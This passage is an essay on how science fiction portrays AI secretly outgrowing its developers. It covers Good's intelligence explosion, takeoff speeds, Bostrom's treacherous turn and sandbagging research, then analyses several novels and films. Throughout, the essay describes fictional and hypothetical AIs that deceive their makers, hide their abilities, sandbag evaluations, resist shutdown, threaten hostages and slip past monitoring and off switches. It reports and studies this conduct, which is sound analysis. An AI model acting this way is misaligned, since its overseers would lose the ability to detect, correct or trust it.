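# How science fiction depicts an AI that secretly outgrows its developers, and what these stories assume about detecting an intelligence explosion

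## The idea of an AI that outgrows its makers unseen

In Edmond Hamilton's story "The Metal Giants" (1926), which *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* summarises, a scientist builds a metal brain and makes it conscious. While he is away, the brain starts building mindless metal giants, three hundred feet high, to take over the world.

Later writers have returned to this situation many times, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now discuss a version of it as a real possibility. A hidden takeoff is a period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it while its developers fail to notice or badly underrate the change. The endpoint is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A story about a hidden takeoff has to explain how the people closest to a machine could be so wrong about it, and the explanation always contains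 assumptions about how people measure a machine's abilities and who hears the results.

### Good's argument

The reasoning behind most of these stories dates from the first years of electronic computing. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), traces a specific mechanism for this to a 1959 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good.

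In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave the version of this idea that people still quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

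Good also answered two objections. The first came from a science fiction story, which he does not name, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could instead improve itself, gradually and "out of all recognition", by acquiring new equipment. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence because human brains are easier to make by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that double the money would buy ultraintelligence. On that view, a project passes through the human level quickly, and its staff have little time to study a machine at that level.

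In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined that people would educate a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" he meant faster than any science had ever developed, with medicine, for example, making giant strides every month. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. Three years later he said only that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

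Neither account of the explosion explains how anyone would know that it had begun. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist Vernor Vinge observed that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. Good did not discuss detection either, perhaps because he saw no need to. He pictured an enormously expensive machine whose owners would train it and set it problems, and it is hard to see how they could overlook what they had built.

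The argument does not depend on the makers' attention, though, because each step concerns only what a machine can do. Good's reply about the machine that fears for its job even describes growth that would be easy to miss, since a machine that adds to itself piece by piece never gives its owners a new machine to examine. His condition that the machine be docile has a similar weakness, because it relies on the machine for advice on how to control it. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good did expect that designers and programmers would not always fully understand the logic of a machine's decision, and he remarked that people would then tend to speak of the machine's "judgement".

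### The current definition

Good started from a kind of machine, but recent work defines an intelligence explosion by the speed of progress. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and many universities, use the term for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less.

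Chan and colleagues describe a version of Good's loop that runs through AI research and development (R&D). As AI systems get better and faster at R&D, the effect is like hiring more and better researchers. This larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use an improved system almost at once, whereas better chips have to be manufactured first. They name four obstacles to the loop. Good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and long training runs take months regardless of the number of researchers. From evidence they call preliminary and sometimes mixed, they conclude that the loop could overcome all four. In one of their calculations, progress is ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation.

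Developers can try to measure a rate, so this definition is more useful to them than Good's. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might report, for instance, the share of research contributions that AI systems produce or the pace at which algorithms become more efficient. But they concede in a note that it is tricky to state precisely what would count as an intelligence explosion, and they leave that to future work. A 2023 survey of machine learning researchers used a different threshold: technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years.

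Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, reports that survey and warns, "We could easily cross the threshold without realising." Her reason is that training runs produce abilities that surprise even the developers. This doesn't prove her point, since a developer can be surprised by a new ability and still find it soon afterwards. But as long as nobody agrees where the threshold lies, it is hard to show that she is wrong.

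### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Here, a "fast" takeoff lasts days or months, and a "slow" one lasts years. Other writers set different boundaries. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate has taken place, uses "soft" for slow and "hard" for fast, and counts a takeoff lasting years or decades as soft.

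Bostrom connected speed with detection directly. In a fast takeoff, he wrote, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to the book, gives his model of what sets the speed:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the first divided by the second. While people do all the research, optimization power grows about as fast as they can add staff and money. Once the system does most of the research, optimization power grows with the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and if recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows even faster. Developers who judged the pace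 by their own headcount and budget would see only the human part of the effort, and would underestimate the total by more each month.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, prefers to measure takeoff by economic growth. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes his definition, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. A slow takeoff by this definition could hardly stay hidden, because the world would be growing visibly richer. But a takeoff inside one laboratory might not affect world output until very late.

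A fast takeoff is easier to miss, but developers can also miss a slower one if they look at the wrong measurements or at none.

### The treacherous turn and sandbagging

A system might also mislead the people watching it. In one form of this, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, then acts against its makers without warning once it is strong enough to succeed.

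Bostrom introduces the idea with a short story of his own. Driverless vehicles and military robots cause fewer accidents as they become more intelligent, so the public concludes from solid data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general system in a sandbox, a closed environment for trials, and find that it behaves better as they make it more intelligent. The test results are as good as they could be, so the researchers let the system out, which dooms humanity.

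The AI need not have planned this from the start. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI aims to make its project's sponsor happy, and for a long time it does so by giving helpful answers and earning money. Once it is intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better, it hides this idea until nobody can stop it. Bostrom also imagines an AI that deliberately malfunctions in an interesting way, so that the engineers who study the failure draw a false lesson and trust the next system too much.

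The researchers in the sandbox story know that their system is becoming more intelligent, because they are raising its intelligence themselves, but they misjudge what it will do. A treacherous turn can therefore happen without a hidden takeoff. Developers can also miss a takeoff in a system that has never tried to deceive anyone, because they underestimate it.

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's real ability on a test. An AI could do this to hide its ability during evaluations, which measure what a system can do or how it tends to behave. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) warns that if models can underperform strategically, any system of rules that relies on evaluations may systematically underestimate them. A low score could come from either sandbagging or real incompetence. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) looks for a statistical test that could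 distinguish the two by behaviour alone, for cases in which the examiner has no access to the system's inner workings.

Neuropsychologists have long faced the same problem with patients who exaggerate their symptoms. One of their methods is a multiple-choice test. With four options per question, a person who knows nothing will get about a quarter right by guessing. A person who scores well below a quarter must know many of the right answers to avoid them. This method works less well on machines. In the experiments of *Below-Chance Blindness*, small language models told to underperform tended to favour certain positions in the list of answers instead of identifying the correct answer and avoiding it, so they produced little of the pattern that the test is designed to detect.

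### Hidden and secret

Stories often conflate hidden takeoffs with secret ones. A takeoff is hidden when the system can do much more than its developers believe it can, and secret when the developers know much more than everyone else.

A takeoff is hidden if the company building the AI doesn't recognize it, and secret if the company knows but doesn't tell outsiders. Either can occur without the other. For example, a company whose tests all score its system too low could publish every result honestly and still have a hidden takeoff. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a company that understands its system and says nothing, and calls this outcome "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". The post predicts that the usefulness of AI will rise smoothly for people inside the companies and in jumps for people outside. AI Futures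 Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that such secrecy makes loss of control more likely and concentrates power. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.) Chan and colleagues note that companies use the relevant systems internally first, so much of AI research could become automated without outsiders seeing it.

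The remedy for secrecy is disclosure, or telling people outside the organisation what a system can do. Disclosure does much less against a hidden takeoff, because a company cannot report an ability it has not found. It might still help if the company had to hand over its raw records, since an outsider could notice what the staff had missed.

### The stories and five questions to ask of them

Eleven works, from the film *The Invisible Boy* (1957) to two scenarios from 2025, are the main cases. In each, the plot depends on the developers being wrong about what their system can do. This excludes most tales of robot rebellion, including Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), where the shock is that the robots stop obeying. The works differ in how the growth escapes notice. *The Invisible Boy* and *Colossus* feature military computers whose builders think they understand them. In *The Adolescence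 of P-1* and *Avogadro Corp*, programmers have taught their programs to hide. *Neuromancer* and *A Fire Upon the Deep* are about precautions that fail. The company behind the system in *Her* never appears, while the developer in *Ex Machina* tests his creation himself. Gwern Branwen's story about Clippy begins with a training run that nobody is watching, and the story of Sable and *AI 2027* take place inside modern AI companies. Because all these works contain the mistake, they can show what it would take for real developers to make it, but not how likely that is.

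Five questions make them comparable:

1. What did the developers believe about the system's abilities, and why?
2. How did the growth stay hidden? The system may have concealed it, the developers' monitoring may have missed it, or there may have been no monitoring. (Monitoring is what developers do to observe a system in training and in use, such as reading logs, scores and records of the resources it consumes.)
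3. Which signs were there to see, whether or not anyone looked?
4. Who noticed?
5. Whom did that person tell, and what came of it?

The questions also apply to stories about treachery, such as Bostrom's tale of the sandbox. His researchers believe that smarter AI is safer, and years of accident figures support them. The AI's good behaviour hides the danger, so every sign they can see wrongly suggests that it is safe. Bostrom allows for someone who suspects the truth, but he explains that nobody would listen to her because earlier alarmists were wrong, industries and careers depend on going ahead, and the test results are excellent. On the last question, his story mentions no outside body that examines the system before the researchers release it.

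## The Invisible Boy and Colossus: military computers their builders thought they understood

Much of *The Invisible Boy*, a 1957 MGM film, is a children's comedy about a ten-year-old and his robot. The film's villain is a military computer that has grown more intelligent over 29 years without its builders noticing, but they still win. In 1966 the British novelist D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, which Universal filmed as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). The military computer in that story outgrows its builders within hours and prints out the evidence in front of them, but they still lose.

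### How the computer got its makers to improve it

In *The Invisible Boy*, Dr. Tom Merrinoe runs a top-secret computer at the fictional Stoneman Institute of Mathematics. It holds the sum of human knowledge, and only he has authority to operate it. According to the film's Turner Classic Movies page, he assures visitors from the Pentagon that the computer cannot act independently.

He is badly wrong. Over the years the computer has recommended changes to its own design, and the staff have made them because its advice is usually right. Some of the changes served the machine's purposes, raising its intelligence and eventually giving it what Merrinoe describes as a true personality, with an instinct for survival. The film blog The Motion Pictures (2015) remarks that the computer "may have been deceiving them all with its advice".

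This is possible because the staff trust the computer over their own calculations. In an early scene, General Swayne and Colonel Macklin ask it to check the fuel estimates for an experimental rocket, and when its figure differs from theirs, the scientists adjust the rocket. If they treat its advice about its own circuits the same way, each change improves the machine's advice, which makes the staff readier to accept the next change. Unlike Good's machine of 1965, which could improve itself piece by piece, Merrinoe's computer has people do the work, so its recommendations have to look like ordinary engineering.

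Checking the machine's accuracy would not have exposed it. Suppose that the staff asked one question a day. In 29 years they would have received about 10,600 answers, and a handful of self-serving ones would have disappeared among them. Those few might even have passed as correct, since the changes really did produce a better computer. The staff needed to ask whether they could still control the machine after each change, and the obvious adviser on that question was the machine. (Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* takes the device further, with an archive whose instructions build the machine.)

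Conlan's (2023) *The Invisible Boy (Pan Productions, MGM, 1957)* recounts how Merrinoe discovers from the computer's old punch cards that it has overridden its restraints seven times in 29 years. Conlan writes that the machine managed to "hack itself", which suggests that it worked alone. But its makers carried out the changes and could have asked what each one was for. The evidence was on file throughout, and nobody had read it as a series. Merrinoe explains the pattern to his colleagues only after the computer has taken his son hostage.

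Other signs appear within days. On the machine's suggestion, Merrinoe leaves his son Timmie alone with it one Saturday afternoon, and it hypnotises the boy with its lights. That evening Timmie, who has never played chess well, beats his father easily. The next day he repairs Robby the Robot, which the institute had shelved as a failure, and has it walk into the scientists' common room, but they are not impressed. Manapop, a review site, points out that dozens of scientists had failed to get the robot working, and the reviewer in Fantasy Literature's *The Invisible Boy directed by Herman Hoffman* could not work out why no adult gives it a second look. The reviewers treat this indifference as a plot hole, and it probably is one. The repair is still the clearest sign in the film that the computer can do something its makers never expected, because Timmie gained his new skills during one afternoon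 with it.

### Why Merrinoe's warning fails

The computer reveals itself when Merrinoe's wife reports Timmie missing. It tells Merrinoe that it is holding the boy and will kill him unless it receives a numerical combination. Swayne and other officers investigate and deny Merrinoe access to the computer, although he knows it best.

By this time the computer also controls some of the staff. Timmie had connected Robby to it so that the robot would no longer stop him from doing dangerous things, and the computer used the connection to take command of Robby. Robby then abducts scientists and officers one at a time and puts electronic implants in them. The scheme comes to light when Colonel Macklin is murdered and the doctor performing the autopsy finds a transistor assembly in the body.

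Merrinoe now has physical evidence as well as an explanation, and he asks his secretary to place an emergency call to the president. While he waits, he gathers Swayne and the scientists and tells them what the machine has become and that at least two of them are under its control. When the president returns the call, the scientists wrestle Merrinoe away from the telephone and assure the president that the project is stable.

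Merrinoe made a mistake by telling the people he suspected before he told anyone outside. The president is in a worse position, because several senior scientists agree that all is well and nothing in their voices shows that a machine is directing them. To learn the truth, he would need someone outside the institute who could examine the computer, and a top-secret project has few such people. He eventually orders troops to stop the rocket operation, but Robby walks through their gunfire and flamethrowers and boards the rocket. The computer intends to control the earth from orbit.

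An old precaution helps save everyone, because the computer still lacks the combination, which only Merrinoe knows. Reviewers describe its purpose differently. According to TCM, the computer needs it to gain access to the military rocket, while according to Manapop, it would let the machine leave the building without setting off explosives the builders had installed. Conlan adds that Merrinoe keeps a copy in a safe-deposit box, to be opened only after his death. In all these versions, the builders have kept back something the computer cannot get by being clever, so it has to resort to threats. It orders Robby to torture Timmie, but Merrinoe still refuses to give up the combination.

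The rest of the story depends on luck or sentiment. Robby cannot bring himself to hurt the boy, and the computer suddenly shuts down. When father and son later come to destroy the computer, it hypnotises them both, and Robby destroys it instead. Fantasy Literature's reviewer found the ending anticlimactic because turning off the power seemed enough to remove the danger, at least for a while.

Critics have generally thought the film odd but more intelligent than it looks. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Invisible Boy, The* calls it well written and well made, and describes its computer as malign, fully aware and "probably the first such AI in movies". The entry also reads a moral into the film, that a robot with a human shape deserves more trust than a computer without one. That moral fits the ending but would be little help to anyone inspecting a computer. For AllMovie, Bruce Eder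 called the film partly a meditation on artificial intelligence exceeding people's ability "to control or understand it", and thought the scientist's conversations with the machine anticipated *Colossus*. Sindelar (2006), in *The Invisible Boy (1957)*, was unimpressed by his first two viewings, until an essay by the film historian Bill Warren persuaded him that the plot was sophisticated. He and Conlan both complain that the comic first half does not suit the dark second half.

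### Colossus asks for a connection

Jones set his novel in the 1990s. Charles Forbin, a professor of cybernetics, has built Colossus to control the American nuclear arsenal from inside the Rocky Mountains. He tells the President he has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power. The President, eager to be rid of the burden, dismisses them and announces to the world that a machine is now responsible for the nation's defence.

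Soon after its activation, Colossus prints a message that nobody has requested: "FLASH THERE IS ANOTHER MECHANISM". The Soviet Union has built a similar computer, Guardian. In the newspaper commentary *Dark Side of All-Powerful AI Predicted in 1966 Science Fiction Novel*, Savino (2023) takes this message as the machine's first sign of self-awareness. The message is weak evidence of self-awareness, because a defence computer is meant to find an enemy's secret weapons. Savino also notes that Colossus's answers go from quick to almost instantaneous. Anyone could have measured that change with a stopwatch, but faster answers don't necessarily mean a more intelligent machine.

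Colossus's next message, a request to communicate with Guardian, is harder to explain away. The novel's publisher, Hachette Australia, says of Forbin, "The computer he built shouldn't be able to ask at all". Forbin therefore has direct evidence that he has misjudged his machine, but he agrees to the request because talking to Guardian seems compatible with defending the country. Merrinoe's staff similarly approved the changes their computer wanted because those changes made sense as part of its job.

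### From the multiplication table to new physics

In the film, once the machines can talk, Colossus starts by sending the multiplication table. Polster and Ross transcribe the scene, which begins about 27 minutes in, in *Colossus*, a page from their collection on mathematics in the movies. The Computer History Museum's *Colossus*, a still from the film, shows the line "6X1=6" on a large four-sided display above the control room, where everyone on duty can read it.

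Nobody is worried yet. The director of the CIA calls to ask whether this is Forbin's idea of a colossal sense of humour, and Forbin replies that it will be more interesting when the machine starts dividing. His colleague Cleo Markham makes the best guess, which is that Colossus is looking for common ground with Guardian.

In less than an hour the transmission has passed through trigonometry and reached calculus. Forbin notices that it differs from the calculus he knows. One of the staff compares the pace to five years at Caltech in 15 seconds, and another fears that the system will break down. Forbin has a technician print the machine's current output, studies the page, and says that it is "way beyond" him, deep in "finite absolutes", a field the screenwriters appear to have invented.

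A colleague concludes that the printout must be beyond any human's knowledge. Forbin disagrees, because they can analyse it all in detail and it might become new knowledge for mankind. Guardian begins to answer only after this exchange. When the President calls, Forbin reports that a few hours' study of the printout has already yielded a new statement of gravitation and a confirmation of a theory of the expanding universe. He sounds delighted as he says that science seems to be advancing hundreds of years within seconds.

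Colossus's climb from multiplication to calculus in under an hour may be weak evidence of how fast it is learning, though it impresses the staff. If Markham is right, Colossus began with multiplication so that Guardian could follow, and it could have known calculus all along. The physics is better evidence, since no person had taught it that. Either way, Forbin's people had underrated Colossus, and they find this out within hours of the link opening.

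Forbin has some reason to trust the printout, because it gives him a complete record of the exchange, which many developers in these stories lack. But a record helps only if people can read it faster than events move, and his team needs hours to study what the machines send in moments. Soon the team cannot read the messages at all. An essay on a University of Southern California site, also titled *Colossus*, describes how the two computers progress from calculus to an "intersystem language" that only they understand.

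In the novel, too, the machines begin communicating through mathematics, then exchange theories beyond existing human knowledge, too quickly for either side to monitor. Both governments begin to worry that their computers are more capable than originally estimated, but the leaders decide to cut the link mainly to protect their military secrets.

### A machine without a switch

Colossus and Guardian demand the link back. When the leaders refuse, each machine fires a missile at the other's country, and neither will shoot the missiles down until the connection is restored. The leaders give in. In the novel, the computers then destroy both missiles in flight, but the explosions still kill thousands. In the film, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project*, the American missile reaches its target and Colossus's side intercepts the Soviet one.

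The makers can do nothing else, because they designed the system to prevent interference. Kirkus Reviews (1967) quoted the novel's rule that once the machine has started, "no human being can touch Colossus", let alone turn it off. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* finds the film's machine very believable with one major exception, that its engineers would leave nobody able to unplug it. The *Colossus* essay says the whole premise depends on irrevocable control, finds the President "bizarrely complacent", and calls the film's critique of technology so obvious and implausible that it has little effect.

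Jones does give the government a motive for leaving out an off switch. It wants a deterrent that no enemy can disable and no frightened leader can misuse, and a switch would weaken both protections. One of the senior mathematicians on Forbin's staff is a Soviet spy, who might have used one. These risks make the design less foolish than the critics suggest, but the builders have to be right about the machine on the first day, since they cannot correct a mistake afterwards. Sci-fi Interfaces concedes that deciding who should be able to shut the machine down, and when, is not a trivial problem.

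Colossus has no reason to hide, because it controls the missiles from its first hour. It can ask for what it wants and print its discoveries for everyone to see. Bostrom's treacherous AI behaves well while it is weak, a stage Colossus never goes through. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls Colossus an AI of the old school, "emotionless, arrogant and practically omnipotent", and contrasts it with the neurotic HAL of *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968).

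Merrinoe discovers the truth after 29 years, but the discovery is still useful because he has not yet handed over the combination. Forbin discovers it almost at once and tells the President, who consults his Soviet counterpart, but this achieves nothing. Detection helps only while someone can still act on it, and in *Colossus* that time ended when the President gave the machine control. Before then Forbin could offer only doubts, because the surprising abilities that would have supported them appeared after the handover.

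This comparison simplifies both films. Merrinoe's refusal holds the computer back, but a disobedient robot defeats it, and nobody could plan on having one. Critics also disagreed about the moral of *Colossus*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reads the film as preferring human idiocy, even at the risk of a third world war, to surrendering human autonomy to machines. The *Colossus* essay focuses more on responsibility and notes that the scientists who built the computer, Forbin above all, escape punishment and blame.

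In the novel, Forbin tries to take back the power he gave Colossus. By then it monitors him constantly through cameras and microphones, so he and Markham pretend to be lovers to pass messages in private. He and Guardian's creator, Academician Kupri, plan to disable both sides' warheads gradually during routine maintenance. The machines order Kupri's execution. Colossus detects the sabotage, detonates one of the altered warheads in its silo and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles.

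## The Adolescence of P-1 and Avogadro Corp: programs whose programmers taught them to hide

In *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), by Thomas J. Ryan, and *Avogadro Corp* (2011), by William Hertling, a programmer secretly uses computers in ways their owners would forbid, and his program then carries the deception much further than he intended. Merrinoe and Forbin misjudged their computers, but neither was hiding his work from his employer.

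Ryan was a computer troubleshooter, and Hertling was a programmer and a co-founder of the security company Tripwire. Their novels explain in unusual detail where a growing program gets its computing power and why the people paying for it do not object.

### A student's program

In 1974 Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, becomes obsessed with taking control of the university's IBM mainframe. He wants to replace the supervisor, the program that controls everything else running on the machine, with his own. The university expels him. He carries on with rented time on commercial computers and designs his next program to avoid detection so that nobody will throw him off again.

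Gregory gets his method from a magazine article on teaching matchboxes to play tic-tac-toe. Each box holds coloured beads that stand for possible moves, and the player shakes the box and draws one. After a loss, the player removes a bead of the drawn colour from each box used, and after a win he adds one. Bad moves become rare, and in time the boxes stop losing, although nobody has given them a strategy. Gregory's program likewise keeps the routines that work and replaces those that fail.

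*Science Fiction's Intelligent Computers* (Byrd, 1981), an article in the computer magazine BYTE, quotes the program's goals from *The Adolescence of P-1*. The program is to spread from one computer to the next and acquire storage, but only as much as it can take "without interrupting the operation of the host". Its secondary goal is "the avoidance of detection". If necessary, it is to delete itself entirely so that the host can keep running.

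The rule about not interrupting the host probably hides the program better than any disguise could, because operators investigate when jobs run late or fail. By contrast, a graduate student's self-spreading program brought down about 6,000 government and university computers in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Was Science-Fiction Novel Germ of a Computer Virus?*, and the FBI was soon investigating.

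### Silence after the kill command

Gregory releases his program in September 1974, and within two days it controls 114 systems. Alarmed, he makes what Kirkus Reviews (1977) calls "desperate attempts to scuttle it" before anyone notices his part in the affair. He sends a routine to destroy it, and when the program stops answering him, he assumes it is dead. He then decides to "become an adult" and forgets that it ever existed, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Cybersecurity Canon Candidate Book Review* (2018).

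In fact the destruct routine has failed. Gregory can monitor the program only by typing a command that makes it report how many systems and how much memory it holds. Its silence could mean that it has been destroyed or that it has learned to ignore the command. Gregory should be more worried than he is, since he built the program to avoid detection and has just given it a reason to avoid him.

He could have settled the question by finding out whether the storage on any of the 114 systems was free again. But only the systems' operators could have checked, and to ask them he would have had to give up the secrecy that protected him and explain how he knew that something was missing.

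### How two drives become a mind

Over the next two years the program, now calling itself P-1 for "Privileged One", spreads across North America. Palo Alto Networks describes how P-1 falsifies the computers' usage reports and uses its access to banks to hide the cost of its telephone traffic. *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014* (2014) quotes a passage in which P-1 takes 18 of the 48 megabytes at one site without slowing the computer. By the time it controls 7,700 systems, it is keeping a history of its decisions to learn from. This file, the best record of the takeoff, eventually fills 115 megabytes spread over two dozen systems.

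About three years after P-1's release, the mainframe at the company where Gregory now works suspends operations and types "CALL GREGORY". Gregory first thinks a person at a remote site is typing the messages. Then he enters his old status command and learns that P-1 controls 20,195 systems with a total of 5,805 megabytes of storage. The PorPor Books Blog's *Book Review* (2011) dates the scene to late 1976, while other summaries put it in 1977.

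P-1 theorizes that it came to life because its search for resources was close enough to hunger, and its avoidance of detection close enough to fear. Together these started a mind once there was enough storage to hold one. To get more storage, P-1 has to learn about the telephone network that connects computers. It also has to learn what could destroy it, and finds that power failures and people could. It studies people by reading what publishers and newspapers keep on their computers, and while examining its own code it finds Gregory's name in the programmer's remarks.

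The same two drives explain the program's character. In a 2022 Goodreads review of *The Adolescence of P-1*, Jay finds the grown program haughty, aggressive and paranoid, and thinks this consistency makes an otherwise amusing premise more believable.

Bostrom's treacherous AI hides only once it is intelligent enough to see why it should, whereas P-1 hides from its first hour, when it understands nothing, because Gregory has told it to. Anyone waiting for P-1 to become cunning enough to deceive its makers would have missed that it was already hiding.

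### The break-in that exposes P-1

P-1's two drives conflict when it becomes ambitious. It wants a safe home with more memory and suspects that the government has one in West Virginia, a top-secret computing complex called Pi Delta. It tries to learn more through two machines that seem to be linked to the complex, but security there is so tight that the staff quickly discover the attempt.

Burke, an agent of the Navy's Criminal Investigation Division, follows the trail, works out that the intruder is a program, and traces it to Gregory. Thousands of operators have missed P-1 on their machines, where it takes only what they are not using. But at Pi Delta an unauthorised request is alarming even if it does no damage.

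P-1 also reveals itself to Gregory because it wants better memory. A scientist named Hundley is developing a new kind of storage large enough to hold the whole program in one place, and P-1 needs a person to recruit him. P-1 supplies the money, and Gregory sets up a company to build the device. Gregory now knows more about P-1 than anyone else, but he helps it instead of reporting it.

P-1 remains dangerous after Burke's discovery. Under threat of arrest, Gregory and Hundley go to Pi Delta and persuade P-1 to monitor security there for the government. P-1 compiles personality profiles of everyone it deals with, decides that Burke is a threat and alters a flight controller's display, which leads the controller to give Burke's plane fatal instructions. The military later decides that P-1 is unstable and storms the building. Soldiers kill Gregory, and P-1 sets off explosives that destroy everything.

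Months later Gregory's widow, Linda, types "p 1" on a terminal at Waterloo. She is about to leave when it prints "OOLCAY ITAY", Pig Latin for "cool it". Like Gregory, the army wrongly believed the program was gone, this time because a ruined building seemed to prove it.

### Could those mainframes have held a mind?

Byrd thought the novel wildly improbable because he believed no amount of brute force would produce intelligence, not because P-1's hardware was too small. He estimated that P-1 had about 250 times the memory and speed of the largest real computer, the CYBER 205, and added that the true ratio might as easily be 25 or 2,500. A computer could in theory play perfect chess by examining every line of play to the end, but with some 10^120 possibilities the CYBER 205 would need at least 10^105 years, and a machine 250 times as powerful would hardly do better.

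Byrd also doubted that P-1 could have taught itself English. In the novel, it claims to have read Shakespeare and Faulkner, and it reads three newspapers a day. Byrd argued that P-1 could look up every word in a dictionary and still understand nothing, and that in 1981 nobody knew how to write a program that understood English as well as a third grader. The matchbox method works for tic-tac-toe, he wrote, "but that's about all". He suggested that Ryan could have made the story somewhat more plausible by setting it in the 1990s and making Gregory a genius.

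The objection about language is weaker now, since today's language models learn English largely from text, without anyone teaching them what words mean. The hardware now looks like the less plausible part of the story. All of P-1's mainframes together hold less than six gigabytes, and Jay points out that his antiquated iPhone 6 had far more memory and computing power than the machines in the book. P-1's small size also helps it hide, because it takes on average less than 0.3 megabytes per system, which an operator might well overlook. A mind that needed thousands of times as much would be much harder to fit into other people's spare capacity.

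### An email assistant with a budget problem

*Avogadro Corp* came out of a lunchtime argument. In *The lost kickstarter campaign* (2014), Hertling recalls telling a friend that faster computers would inevitably lead to human-level AI. The friend replied that people would have to write the programs, and that they were not clever enough to create something as intelligent as themselves. He challenged Hertling to describe how it could happen, and Hertling answered with a story in which nobody sets out to create such an AI.

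Avogadro is a thinly disguised Google, with its headquarters in Portland, Oregon. David Ryan leads a project there called ELOPe, the Email Language Optimization Project, which analyses a recipient's earlier correspondence and suggests wording that will make an email more persuasive to them. According to a 2014 review on the website Fourmilab, the pilot version works even on members of the project, who know that the program has improved the messages they are reading.

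David has impressed the executives with these results but hasn't told them that ELOPe needs thousands of times as many servers as any other project. The load threatens the reserve capacity that keeps the company's email service running. Gary Mitchell, the vice president responsible for that service, gives David two weeks to reduce the load or lose the servers. David and his chief architect, Mike Williams, cannot make the program efficient enough in time.

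A few days before the deadline, David gives ELOPe a hidden directive to maximise the project's success. It now reads the company's internal email and secretly rewrites any message that mentions ELOPe to get a favourable outcome. David has stopped trying to fix the software and is using it to persuade his managers to pay for it.

### Why nobody objects to the requests

Suppose a manager writes to a colleague to ask whether ELOPe really needs more machines. ELOPe changes the message in transit, so the colleague reads a reasonable case for providing them and approves the request. The approval is real, and the colleague has the authority to give it. To discover the change, the two would have to compare the message sent with the message received, which colleagues rarely have a reason to do.

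In this way, ELOPe obtains 5,000 servers from other divisions and experts in high-performance computing to improve its code. It also persuades developers to connect it to more of the company's systems. Howitt (2019), in *Cyber Canon Book Review*, reports that ELOPe later reads employees' private chats and listens to their phone calls. Like the staff in *The Invisible Boy*, the employees build the improvements themselves and think they are doing ordinary work.

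Howitt, who reviewed the novel for a list of cybersecurity books, calls ELOPe's techniques social engineering, or tricking people into giving access or help. He says most security professionals have already seen all of them. He likes that the novel spends little time on the program's self-awareness and concentrates on how little effort it takes to fool people. Fourmilab's reviewer doubts that anyone could say whether ELOPe is conscious. The plot works either way, since a program that is very good at persuasion and can alter everyone's mail could do most of what ELOPe does without being conscious.

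The first sign of trouble is the arrival of the servers, and the team is thrilled. David wanted ELOPe to win more resources, so he takes its early successes as proof that the trick has worked. He has set no limit beyond which success would alarm him. Later, people who look too closely at the project are locked out of their accounts, and the company orders major upgrades to its floating data centres for no obvious reason. Mike becomes suspicious when a false errand takes him to Wisconsin, out of reach, just when David needs him.

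### The auditor and his paper

Gene Keyes, an old auditor at Avogadro, distrusts computers and works from printed records because "paper doesn't change". Alone in the building during the company's two-week holiday shutdown, he finds one financial discrepancy after another, all pointing in the same direction. He collects the evidence to show to senior management.

Gene prints the accounts, so if ELOPe later alters an entry, his copy will no longer match the screen, and the mismatch will be a clue. Each manager has seen one sensible request, but Gene reads the purchases together and sees money and equipment from many departments going to a single project. Merrinoe's old punch cards gave his computer away in much the same way.

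Gene, David and Mike then try to shut ELOPe down, but it anticipates each attempt. By then it has issued false press releases and is influencing governments. It also earns Avogadro more revenue, which pays for the computing it consumes and gives the company a reason to keep it. As the three prepare for a final confrontation, Mike notices from the news that ELOPe has been fostering peace agreements and steadying financial markets. In his synopsis, Hertling asks whether they should even try to win.

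### A deception that starts with a person

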